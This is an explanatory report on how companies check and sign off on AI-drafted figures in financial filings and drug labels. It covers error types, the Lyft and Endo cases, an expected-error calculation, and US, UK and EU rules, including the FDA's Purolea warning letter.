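# Human sign-off for AI-drafted figures in financial reports and drug labels

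## What a sign-off is, and why a wrong figure can pass unnoticed

A sign-off records that a named, authorised person accepts responsibility for a document or a figure in it. Chief executives and chief financial officers sign for a company's quarterly and annual reports. At a drug manufacturer, the quality unit signs for the papers behind a medicine. This group has legal authority to approve or reject specifications, procedures, labels and batches. Investors rely on the figures in financial reports to buy and sell shares, and clinicians rely on those in drug labels to choose doses. Companies have begun to use generative AI, which composes text from a prompt and any documents the user supplies, to write first drafts of such papers. Someone then has to decide how much checking each figure gets before the responsible person signs.

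The decision is hard because a wrong number, unlike a misspelt word, usually looks like any other number. A wrong figure with no visible sign of being wrong is a silent error.

### Drafting, checking, approving and signing

Drafting produces the text. Checking compares a figure with its source document, which is the ledger, study report or approved record it comes from. A checker can trace the figure in the draft back to the source and confirm that the two agree (tie-out), or produce the figure again from the source without relying on the draft (re-performance). Approving means deciding that a document is ready to go out. An approver may base that decision on the checkers' records, a read-through, or little more than trust in the team. Signing attaches a name to the document.

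In a small company, one person may do all four. In a large one, the signer is the last of many people to handle the figures and often hasn't checked each one. This isn't necessarily negligence, since a finance chief who personally traced every number in an annual report would have time for little else. But the signature then establishes only who is responsible for a figure, and is not evidence that anyone compared it with the ledger.

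### The documents, and what companies let AI draft

In financial reporting, the main documents are the financial statements (balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement) and the notes that explain them. US public companies file these with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, every quarter and every year, along with a narrative called management's discussion and analysis. An earnings press release usually comes out first and contains many of the same numbers.

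A medicine's prescribing information is the regulator-approved text that tells clinicians how to use the drug, including its doses. The printed carton or container label gives the strength, lot number and expiry date. The specifications list the tests that the drug must pass and the limits for each. A tablet strength of 0.25 mg, for example, belongs in all three places and could be entered wrongly in any of them.

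Much of what is public about AI-drafted financial reports goes back to a single Wall Street Journal article from October 2025, Maurer's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here’s Why That Matters*. It reported that the chip-component maker ON Semiconductor had increased its use of AI to draft its financials, especially in sections with few numbers. The company used to ask for one paragraph at a time and had moved on to whole sections of the management discussion. It also used AI to find information for journal entries, which feed into the balance sheet. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was preparing to have its own model write a first draft of its financial statements, possibly for the quarter ending in January. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) later described both companies as already generating first drafts of their filings,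 although Maurer had reported only a plan at Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

Nobody outside the companies can count exactly how common this is, because US rules do not specifically require a company to disclose that AI helped compile a report. Maurer also reported an impromptu poll at a finance executives' event, in which 57 percent of attendees did not use generative AI for external reporting, 28 percent used it and 16 percent used it extensively. Such a poll is weak evidence, but the accounting consultancy Embark cites a stronger source, a 2026 study in the Journal of Accounting Research that found statistically significant use of generative AI in earnings releases, risk disclosures and management discussions through 2024.

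There is less evidence about drug labels. Pharmaceutical Executive's *How AI Is Transforming Drug Labeling* (2026), a commentary by staff of an IT services company that sells to the pharmaceutical industry, states that leading companies have AI write first drafts of labels and people review them for medical accuracy. It doesn't name the companies. It also states that no health authority had explicitly approved AI-generated label sections for submissions as of December 2025.

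Everyone in these accounts promises that people will stay involved, but they are vague about what those people will do. Maurer quotes a Gartner analyst who separates humans "in the loop", who monitor the AI closely, from humans "on the loop", who step in only for exceptions. A board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, preferred "human-in-the-lead" in personal remarks published as the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*. A person could fit any of these descriptions without checking the AI's figures against the ledger.

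### How figures go wrong

Figures in these documents come in three types, and each needs a different check. A copied figure, such as last quarter's revenue or a tablet strength, has an exact original that the checker can compare it with. A calculated figure, such as a profit margin or a dose worked out from body weight, may not appear in any source, so the checker has to confirm the inputs and redo the calculation. An estimated figure, such as a reserve for returned goods or a shelf life projected from early stability tests, depends on judgement. The checker needs the assumptions and the method, and two competent people may still arrive at different numbers.

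Copied figures mostly go wrong in unit, scale, sign, period or source. Calculated figures can carry over any of these errors from their inputs, and the arithmetic can also be wrong. Estimates can rest on a poor assumption, and someone can then miscopy them into the next document. An AI draft can also include a figure of any type that has no origin at all. The financial examples below show how a draft could get real figures wrong, using the results that the US ride-hailing company Lyft (2024) published for the end of 2023. The drug examples are made up.

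| Error | In a financial report | In a drug document |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | A rise of 50 basis points (half a percentage point) becomes a rise of 50 percent | 50 micrograms becomes 50 milligrams |
| Wrong scale | Goodwill of 257,791 thousand dollars lands in a table headed "in millions" | 0.25 mg becomes 2.5 mg |
| Wrong sign | Adjusted earnings of minus $248.3 million lose their brackets and turn into a profit | Storage at −20 °C becomes storage at 20 °C |
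| Wrong period | The third quarter's $92.0 million stands in for the fourth quarter's $66.6 million | A 12-month stability result stands in for the 24-month one |
| Wrong source | Adjusted net income of $71.1 million replaces the net loss of $26.3 million | The adult dose appears in the section on children |
| Bad arithmetic | $222.4 million divided by $13,775.2 million comes out as 1.9 percent (it is 1.6) | 5 mg per kg for a 12 kg child comes out as 50 mg (it is 60) |
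| Invention | A forecast of 2024 revenue, where Lyft gave none | A side-effect rate that no trial measured |
| Omission | The yearly net loss appears without the note that it includes $497.0 million of stock-based compensation | The lower dose for severe liver impairment is missing |

Unit errors like this do reach the public. Packaging World's *Potentially Life-Threatening Issues Lead to Voluntary Medicine Recalls* reported that Pfizer recalled one lot of Children's Advil in 2018 because the dosing cup was marked in teaspoons (about five millilitres each) while the label gave the dose in millilitres. Customers had complained about the mismatch.

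A checker who confirms every figure in a draft can still miss one that was left out. Finding an omission requires starting from the source document and checking that each figure that should be in the draft is there.

Fluent text hides all eight errors because a sentence can read equally well with almost any number in it. A forecast that margins will widen by 500 basis points is as grammatical and sounds as confident as a forecast of 50, so nothing in the wording alerts someone reading for sense. Rough human drafts often gave clues, such as a placeholder in brackets, a query in the margin or a clumsy sentence where the analyst was unsure. A language model can write equally polished sentences around a figure it copied correctly, one it miscalculated and one it made up. This explanation is based on reasoning about how prose works, and an experiment on real reviewers would be better evidence.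 Embark warns that plausible AI drafts can contain transposed numbers, conflated periods and missing conditions, but offers no data.

The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports the results of a July 2026 survey of 270 finance leaders, commissioned by the software vendor Datarails. Some 56 percent said that team members had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. When two such outputs disagree on a copied or calculated figure, at least one is wrong, and a colleague who has seen only one can't tell from the page whether it is correct. Of all respondents, 96 percent said they spent at least a tenth of their working day verifying or correcting AI output. Datarails sells to finance leaders, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

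### Two wrong figures that got through without AI

On 13 February 2024, Lyft forecast in its earnings release that its adjusted profit margin would expand by about 500 basis points that year, when the correct figure was 50. Its shares rose more than 60 percent in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2024) before an analyst questioned the number on the earnings call and the chief financial officer, Erin Brewer, corrected it. A company spokesperson told Business Insider that AI had not generated the release (*Lyft CEO says 'unacceptable' earnings error was 'my bad'*, 2024).

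Lyft had reviewed its statement. Its chief executive, David Risher, said that several people spend hours checking and double-checking these statements, and in an account carried by NBC Boston he spoke of "thousands of eyes". He also said that the error was on him because he was the chief executive. This is sign-off in its pure form, since he took responsibility for a figure without claiming to have checked it.

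The wrong figure was also in Lyft's slide deck, so comparing the release with the slides would not have revealed the error. Comparing it with Brewer's prepared remarks for the call would have, because they had the correct figure of 50 basis points. Simple arithmetic would also have exposed the error. Lyft's margin in 2023 was 1.6 percent, so an increase of 500 basis points would have made it 6.6 percent for 2024. Yet a few lines earlier in the same release, Lyft forecast 1.4 to 1.5 percent for the first quarter. To reach 6.6 percent for the year, the remaining three quarters would have had to average roughly 8 percent, about three times the margin of the third quarter of 2023. The forecast was an estimate, but nothing suggests that the judgement behind it failed, because the error came from someone adding a zero when copying it.

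Errors like this are easy to make. The trade publication CFO Dive made another tenfold error in its report on the correction, giving 50 basis points as .05 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

The drug case began at a packaging contractor. In July 2024 the US drug maker Endo recalled one lot of clonazepam, a medicine for seizures and panic disorder, because some cartons gave the strength as 0.125 mg when the tablets held 0.25 mg (Endo, 2024). A patient prescribed the lower dose could have taken twice as much. Endo warned of possibly life-threatening breathing problems, though it had no reports of harm. HMP Global Learning Network's *Mislabeled Drug Under Class I Recall* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Four months later, after further investigation, Endo widened the recall to 17 lots in all, according to Managed Healthcare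 Executive's *Endo Recalls 16 Lots of Clonazepam Due to Mislabeling*.

Endo blamed an error at the third-party packager, and its July announcement does not describe how anyone checked the cartons. The cartons reached retail pharmacies nationwide, so any review that took place missed the error. The blister strips inside carried the right strength. The affected cartons also had a different product code from the correct ones, a second wrong number that a comparison with the product record could have caught. Because the tablets and blisters were right, a careful sign-off on the label text would not have helped without a check of the printed carton.

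### How many errors remain after the checks

Both cases raise the question of how many wrong figures a review should be expected to miss. Wrong figures left after all checks are residual errors, and a short formula gives their expected number:

**Residual errors = N · p · (1 − a) · (1 − d)**

Here N is the number of figures in the draft, and the error rate, p, is the share of them that are wrong before any check. The detection rates are a, the share of wrong figures that automatic checks catch, and d, the share of the remaining wrong figures that human reviewers catch.

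A long report could plausibly contain 2,000 figures, since one summary table in Lyft's release holds 48. Suppose 1 percent of the figures are wrong, automatic checks catch half of those, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the rest. These rates are chosen only to illustrate the calculation. The draft starts with 20 wrong figures, 10 remain after the automatic checks, and 4 remain after review.

With the same numbers, each figure has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 of being wrong and passing the checks. The probability that all 2,000 figures are correct is therefore 0.998^2000, or about 0.018. So even though the checks removed four out of five errors, there is about a 98 percent chance that the signed document contains at least one wrong figure.

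That 98 percent assumes that errors occur independently, and often they do not. A wrong scale at the head of a table makes every row beneath it wrong. If errors came in blocks of five figures that reviewers either caught or missed together, an average of 4 errors per document would still remain, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 55 percent because the errors would be concentrated in fewer documents.

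The human catch rate also needs care, because automatic checks tend to remove the easy errors, such as a column that does not add up, and leave people with harder ones. A team that catches 60 percent of all errors in a trial might catch only 30 percent of those the automatic checks miss. If the checks leave 10 wrong figures, 7 would then remain after human review, instead of the 4 calculated from the 60 percent rate.

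The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a rounding slip in a footnote or a tenfold dose. Financial reporting distinguishes errors by materiality, which is whether a misstatement would matter to a reasonable investor. The formula leaves out the effect of false alarms too. A check with a high false positive rate, the share of correct items that it flags as wrong, takes up time that reviewers need for real errors.

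Under the original assumptions, the reviewers would have to catch about 99.5 percent of the wrong figures that reach them, instead of 60 percent, to bring the chance of any remaining error down to 5 percent.

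## What the law asks of those who sign financial figures

US law requires a public company to keep reasonably accurate books and working controls, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must sign certifications covering both the financial report and the controls behind it. The law does not require the report to be free of wrong figures, and no statute or SEC rule sets a detection rate that reviewers must reach.

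### Books and controls

The oldest of these duties dates from 1977, when Congress added section 13(b)(2) to the Securities Exchange Act as part of a law against bribery abroad. The section requires a company to keep books, records and accounts that accurately reflect its transactions "in reasonable detail" (SEC, *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions*). The company must also maintain internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances", among other things, that staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised and record them as necessary (OpenJurist, *15 USC 78m*).

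The statute defines "reasonable" by what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) cites a 1981 speech by Harold Williams, then the agency's chairman, who explained that reasonableness is not an "absolute standard of exactitude".

When the staff judge whether an error breaches the books-and-records duty, they consider its significance, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Insignificant errors that systems or recurring processes produce in the normal course of business generally do not count as a breach. A company could argue that this covers an occasional small slip by a drafting tool. The argument is much weaker once somebody has noticed the slip, because the staff think that leaving an error uncorrected is unlikely to be reasonable when the fix costs little, and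 replacing a miscopied number before filing costs almost nothing.

The SEC can bring a civil case over inaccurate books without proving that anyone meant to mislead. A criminal case requires proof that someone knowingly falsified the books, or knowingly circumvented or failed to implement internal accounting controls.

### What the two officers certify

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives personally certify their company's financial reports. Section 302, "Corporate responsibility for financial reports" (U.S. Code, 2019), requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and its financial information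 fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.

In the same certificate, the two officers accept responsibility for the controls. They certify that they have designed the controls so that material information reaches the people who sign, and that they have evaluated how well the controls work. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

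The words "to their knowledge" give an honest signer only limited protection. A finance chief who doesn't know that a tool swapped two quarters' revenue has not lied about revenue, but she has also vouched for the controls that should have revealed the swap. Investigators would ask what those controls were and why she thought they worked. If she knew that nobody compared the tool's figures with the ledger, she would struggle to answer.

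Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties, which apply only to officers who know that the report they are certifying does not meet the requirements. They face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they certify it wilfully.

Neither certificate prescribes how the officer must review the report, and neither mentions tie-out, samples or a minimum number of figures to check. The officers sign the same words whether an analyst, an outside law firm or a language model wrote the first draft. They can't pass the certification on to a software vendor, so using AI doesn't shift any of their responsibility.

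The certificates accompany quarterly and annual reports, including the management discussion that ON Semiconductor drafts with AI, but not earnings releases. Lyft issued its mistaken forecast without either certificate, although the general ban on defrauding investors still applied to the forecast.

### The annual assessment of controls

Section 404 requires a yearly report on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures meant to keep published accounts reliable. According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, management must accept responsibility for adequate controls and assess their effectiveness at the end of the fiscal year. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion, under its own auditing standards. SEC rules require management to use a recognised framework, usually the one from COSO, a committee of accounting bodies. COSO issued guidance on generative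 AI in 2026. Management must also keep documents that support its conclusion.

Management can't call ICFR effective if it has a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Because the test is whether such an error could get through, a company can have a material weakness even in a year when every figure it published was right.

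Suppose a tool drafts the notes to the accounts, and the only check is the finance director's read-through, which is one kind of management review control. If that read-through is unlikely to catch a large figure from the wrong period, the company has a problem even if no such figure turned up this year.

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) covers the financial statements and their notes. The management discussion largely falls under broader disclosure controls, which the chief executive and chief financial officer evaluate every quarter but the auditor gives no opinion on. A company that keeps AI out of its statements but lets it draft the management discussion is therefore using it where controls get less outside testing. That may still be sensible because the discussion contains more prose, but the discussion also repeats many figures from the statements.

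### Why a 4 percent error can be material

Both the certificates and the ICFR assessment depend on materiality. Under the Supreme Court's test, which the SEC staff quote in Bulletin 99, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Accountants had long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent was not material unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by senior managers.

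The SEC staff accept 5 percent as a first step, but they wrote that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". Their bulletin is an interpretation, not a binding Commission rule, but it explains how they approach the question.

The bulletin opens with a hypothetical company that has overstated its net income by 4 percent and its earnings per share by two cents. No item in its accounts is off by more than 5 percent. The staff give no further figures, so the ones below are invented to fit.

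The company has 100 million shares. An accountant uses an AI tool to prepare a journal entry for freight, and the tool uses last quarter's bill of $5.0 million instead of this quarter's $7.5 million. The error understates costs by $2.5 million and, with tax at 20 percent, overstates net income by $2.0 million.

| | Correct | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200.0 million | $200.0 million | none |
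| Costs | $137.5 million | $135.0 million | 1.8 percent |
| Profit before tax | $62.5 million | $65.0 million | 4 percent |
| Tax | $12.5 million | $13.0 million | 4 percent |
| Net income | $50.0 million | $52.0 million | 4 percent |
| Earnings per share | $0.50 | $0.52 | 4 percent |
| Analysts' forecast of $0.51 | missed by a cent | beaten by a cent | |
| Change from $51.0 million a year earlier | down 2 percent | up 2 percent | |

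The error is very probably material, even though every line passes the 5 percent test. It hides a missed forecast and makes a fall in profit look like a rise, and the staff list both effects among the reasons why a small misstatement may be material. They also ask whether the item can be measured precisely or only estimated. Freight bills are exact, so the company can't blame the imprecision of an estimate.

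Checking the draft against the ledger would not have caught the error, because the ledger contains the same wrong amount and all the totals add up. A checker would have had to compare the amount with the carrier's invoices.

If the tool had instead put $2.5 million of travel costs under office costs, total costs and net income would still be right, and few investors would care. The staff's list also includes a breached loan covenant, a bonus that managers would not otherwise have earned, a loss reported as a profit and a concealed unlawful transaction. An error in a small division can also matter if management has told investors that the company's future depends on that division. If managers expect a known error to move the share price sharply, they should take that into account. The bulletin covers financial statements, and Lyft's forecast was outside them, but the jump in its share price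 leaves little doubt that investors cared about the forecast.

Some companies have also used the room for judgement to argue to the SEC that an error well above 5 percent of profit was immaterial because profit was unusually low that year.

When there are several errors, the staff want the company to consider each one separately and then all of them together. Errors that are harmless alone can add up to a misleading subtotal. A material error can still mislead even if another error offsets it. For example, if a company materially overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is right but its statements are still misleading. The staff urge particular care when using an error in an estimate to offset an error in an item that can be measured exactly.

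The bulletin gives guidance only on misstatements that someone has identified while preparing or auditing the accounts (Federal Register, 1999), so it does not cover silent errors. A reviewer cannot weigh an error that nobody has found, and before sign-off can only ask how wrong each figure would have to be to change an investor's view. In the example, overstating net income by $1 million, or 2 percent, would have been enough to hide the missed forecast.

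### SEC enforcement and AI

The SEC's recent AI cases concern what companies claim about AI, not figures that AI wrote for them. According to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the agency brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. Two were against supposed trading platforms. One of these advertised AI trading signals with 98 percent accuracy but, the SEC alleges, never made a trade. In the third case, GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI models, settled allegations that it had misled investors about its revenue, valuation and customer demand.

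In late October the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that his main concern was accurate disclosure (National Law Review, *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus*, 2026). *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* (Corso, 2026) reported that the agency's lawyers were looking for two kinds of fraud: the use of AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly.

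Mondaq's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a law article, comes closest to a statement on AI-drafted reports. It claims that the SEC is looking for "hallucinated disclosures" and that chief executives can be personally liable if they fail to supervise AI-generated financial reports. The first claim is about marketing materials, and the article cites no case for the second.

None of these accounts mentions an SEC action over an AI-drafted figure in a company's financial report. They come from law firms and the legal press and mostly cover 2026, so they don't rule one out. A complaint about a misstated figure also wouldn't need to mention that AI had drafted the figure.

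### Banks: new guidance that leaves generative AI out

Regulators also supervise the models that banks use to produce numbers. The main text used to be SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on model risk, which is the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the requirement for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

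A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because both are new and changing fast. Banks must decide on controls for these tools through their own governance. The definition of a model also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. So a statistical model that estimates loan losses is covered, but a chatbot that copies the estimate into the annual report and a spreadsheet that adds it to other figures are not.

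*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), confirms that the guidance is not enforceable in itself. The OCC supervises national banks and issued the same guidance. It announced at the time that the regulators would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The OCC began to fill the gap on 4 November, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the US government's new term for AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners. The OCC advises examiners that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. It gives a model "limited to internal drafting assistance" as an example of a lower-risk use. A finance team should be careful with that example, because a draft that ends up in a published report has consequences outside the bank. The OCC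 discloses that it prepared the framework with AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, but it does not disclose how that person checked it.

The law firm Steptoe stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements. But for high-consequence uses, examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A reviewer who gets a finished draft an hour before filing, without the source documents, may have the authority to intervene but lacks the information and practical ability.

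The framework does address wrong numbers in what banks tell their customers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the framework's warning about invented fees and rates and its statement that AI "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations".

### The UK and the European Union

In the UK, the whole board makes a declaration about controls under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes for listed companies. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, the board should review the company's risk management and internal controls at least once a year. In the annual report, it must describe that review and declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also describe any that were not, and what it has done or will do about them.

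The declaration applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, according to PwC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will therefore make their first one in reports published in 2027. Many companies will be new to this. Of 100 companies in a 2023 review by the FRC, 84 reported that they had reviewed their controls, but only 27 reported on all the material ones.

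Provision 29 is wider than section 404 because it covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial and reporting ones. It is also less binding, because the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a board may depart from it and give its reasons. Boards decide which controls are material, and the FRC's guidance suggests they consider price-sensitive reporting and new technologies such as AI. Directors are responsible for the figures themselves under the Companies Act 2006, which forbids them to approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view.

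The EU AI Act expressly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement doesn't apply to drafting company accounts or medicine labels. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Neither kind of drafting is a listed purpose. Software that calculates a patient's dose could fall under the Act as a medical device, but a tool would not do so just because it writes the dosing section of a label.

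Even for high-risk systems, the duty has not yet taken effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EU accounting law already makes the members of a company's management and supervisory bodies collectively responsible for its accounts, whatever tool was used to draft them.

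## What the law asks of those who approve drug labels and specifications

US drug rules, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, are more specific than securities law about who must check what. They require two people for some records and one person and a machine for some tasks, but leave the checking of the text that doctors read to the company. The strength of a 0.25 mg tablet is therefore checked differently in the prescribing information, on the printed carton and in the manufacturing records.

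### The prescribing information

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug must submit the proposed prescribing information to FDA as part of its application. Section 201.56 of the drug regulations requires this text to be accurate and not "false or misleading in any particular", according to *Requirements on content and format of labeling* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. That wording contains no obvious exception for immaterial errors, since a wrong figure in a drug label is inaccurate whether or not any doctor would have prescribed differently.

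Section 201.57 lists the figures the text must contain. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), these include the recommended dose and, as appropriate, the dose range, upper limit, interval between doses and changes needed for children or people with kidney or liver disease. The company must give strengths in metric units. If the drug needs diluting, the text must also give the strength of the final solution, usually in milligrams per millilitre. A summary at the top, called Highlights, repeats the main doses and strengths. A checker can find mismatches by comparing the summary with the full text, but this won't reveal an error that the drafting tool has repeated in both.

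Neither section requires a specific check, such as a second reader, a signature or a comparison with the trial reports. They set the strictest standard of accuracy but give the least instruction on how to meet it. FDA's reviewers may catch a wrong dose before they approve the text, but a company that counts on this is relying on its regulator to do its proofreading.

An error that gets through approval can also be slow to correct. Under section 314.70 in the eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), a company needs FDA's approval for most label changes before it distributes the drug with the new text. If newly acquired information calls for a change such as a stronger warning or a safer dosing instruction, the company may distribute the relabeled drug as soon as FDA receives its request. It can report editorial changes in its annual report.

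Suppose an AI draft gave the maximum daily dose as 40 mg instead of 4 mg, and the label went out with the error in both Highlights and the dosing section. The correction would make the drug safer, but the company would have trouble arguing that its own typing mistake was newly acquired information. The faster route also doesn't cover changes to Highlights. The company could warn doctors and ask FDA to speed up its review, but it could not just correct the label on its own.

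### The printed labels

Cartons and container labels are covered by good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced quality rules for making medicines. Most of the label rules are meant to prevent mix-ups, in which a correct label ends up on the wrong product. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires manufacturers to store the labels for each strength separately and destroy outdated ones. Before packaging, staff must check that the labels are correct and record the check. They must also compare the labels issued for a batch with the label specified in the batch's records. After packaging, they examine a representative sample of finished packs.

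The rules are stricter for cut labels, which arrive as separate pieces and are easy to shuffle. For these, section 211.122(g) requires the packager to choose one of four procedures:

- Reserve a packaging line for each strength of each product.
- Examine every label with electronic or electromechanical equipment.
- If workers apply the labels by hand, examine every label by eye. This must be "performed by one person and independently verified by a second person".
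- Use an automated technique that physically stops a wrong label from going through the machinery.

Only the visual option requires people to look at every label, and two people must do it. The electronic option also frees packagers from reconciling the number of labels issued with the number used and returned, which gives them an incentive to choose it. A scanner that read product codes could have rejected the clonazepam cartons that Endo recalled.

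The regulation calls these label-by-label checks a "100-percent examination", but the scanner or the two workers only compare each label with the one that the company approved. If the approved artwork gives 2.5 mg for a 0.25 mg tablet, 50,000 wrong cartons will match it and pass. Someone has to compare the artwork with the approved strength before printing starts.

### Specifications and master production records

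A drug's master production record is the recipe for every batch. It lists the product's strength, the weight of each active ingredient per tablet, the components and the expected yield. The specifications are the criteria a finished batch must meet before it can be sold.

Section 211.22(c) requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Section 211.100 requires the relevant departments to draft, review and approve production procedures, which the quality unit must then also review and approve. Section 211.186 requires two people to sign the master record. One prepares, dates and signs it by hand, and it must then be "independently checked, dated, and signed by a second person". A separate FDA rule allows a qualifying electronic signature to replace the handwritten one. The record must also contain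 a specimen of each label, including any on the carton, signed and dated by whoever is responsible for approving it.

The regulation doesn't define "independently". At a minimum, the second person should work from the source documents, because two people who rely on the same AI draft are both relying on a single reading of the evidence. Nothing in the eCFR forbids using an AI tool to write the draft that the first person signs.

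A hypothetical batch shows why this check matters. A company plans to make 400,000 tablets of 0.25 mg, which need 100 grams of active ingredient. The AI draft of the master record gives 2.5 mg per tablet and a matching total of 1,000 grams. One worker weighs out 1,000 grams, and a second correctly confirms that the weight agrees with the batch record. The tablets are ten times too strong even though both workers did their jobs correctly.

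The laboratory should still catch this, because section 211.165 requires each batch's strength to be tested against the specification before release. But if the company also used AI to write the specification, from the same wrong starting figure, the limits could be centred on 2.5 mg and the batch would pass. The formula for residual errors multiplies the chances of a miss at each stage, which is valid only if the later checks don't rely on the same wrong figure. Comparing both documents with the strength in the drug application would expose the error.

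### When equipment can replace a person

In 2008 FDA added section 211.68(c), which lets automated equipment replace one of two people in the tasks it lists, provided that "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The company must also calibrate, inspect or check the equipment routinely under a written programme. The listed tasks don't include preparing the master production record.

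| Task | Done by people | Done with automated equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing out an ingredient | A second person examines each container | One person checks |
| Adding an ingredient to the batch | One person adds it and another verifies | One person verifies |
| Calculating the yield | One person calculates and another verifies | One person verifies |
| Cleaning major equipment | One person cleans and another double-checks | One person verifies |
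| Preparing the master production record | One person prepares and signs, another checks and signs | Still two people |

If a company plans to make 400,000 tablets and makes 388,000, for example, the yield is 97 percent. A spreadsheet the company has tested can do that division, and one person then verifies the result. An AI reviewer can't supply the second signature on the master record, however good it is at finding errors, but it could help the person who signs.

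The reasoning behind this predates the 2008 change. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing*, a policy on machines that carry out or check production steps, explains that people are named in batch records to ensure that each significant step was done properly and recorded.

Another paragraph, 211.68(b), is the closest the US rules come to specifying how much checking a computer's figures need. Companies must check the accuracy of formulas and data entering and leaving a computer system, and the amount of checking depends on the system's "complexity and reliability". FDA wrote this with conventional software in mind. For a language model, it suggests heavy checking, since the model is very complex and few companies have measured how reliable it is on their own documents. A company that wanted to check less would need such measurements, but the regulation doesn't set an error rate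 low enough to justify less checking.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA made its clearest statement on AI-drafted documents in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The letter followed a three-day inspection the previous October. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) also describes insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and drugs released without tests for microbes.

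The company had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA replied that a firm that uses AI to create documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with GMP, and that the company's failure to do so had violated section 211.22(c). The quality unit had also failed to make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release or that the plant had adequate production controls.

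Purolea had shipped drugs without process validation, the work of proving that a manufacturing process reliably yields a good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it hadn't known of the requirement because, in the letter's words, its AI agent "never told you it was required". FDA blacked out the agent's name.

To find this omission, somebody needed to look for each of the regulations' requirements in the AI's documents. The letter is good evidence that FDA treats the missing review as a violation in itself. It identifies no wrong figures in those documents, so it is little help in estimating how often AI gets specifications wrong. Under the statute, a drug is adulterated if the company's methods or controls don't conform to GMP, even if nobody shows that a particular tablet is bad. The test for a material weakness in financial controls is similar.

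Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, FDA says any output or recommendation from an AI agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. FDA doesn't explain in the letter what counts as a sufficient review, so a quality manager who skimmed a 60-page procedure and signed it might claim to have cleared it. For a master record, she would still need a second person's independent check.

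NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* describes this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant cited in the article, considers it the first to detail the flaws of using AI in quality systems. FDA gave AI its own heading in the letter, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

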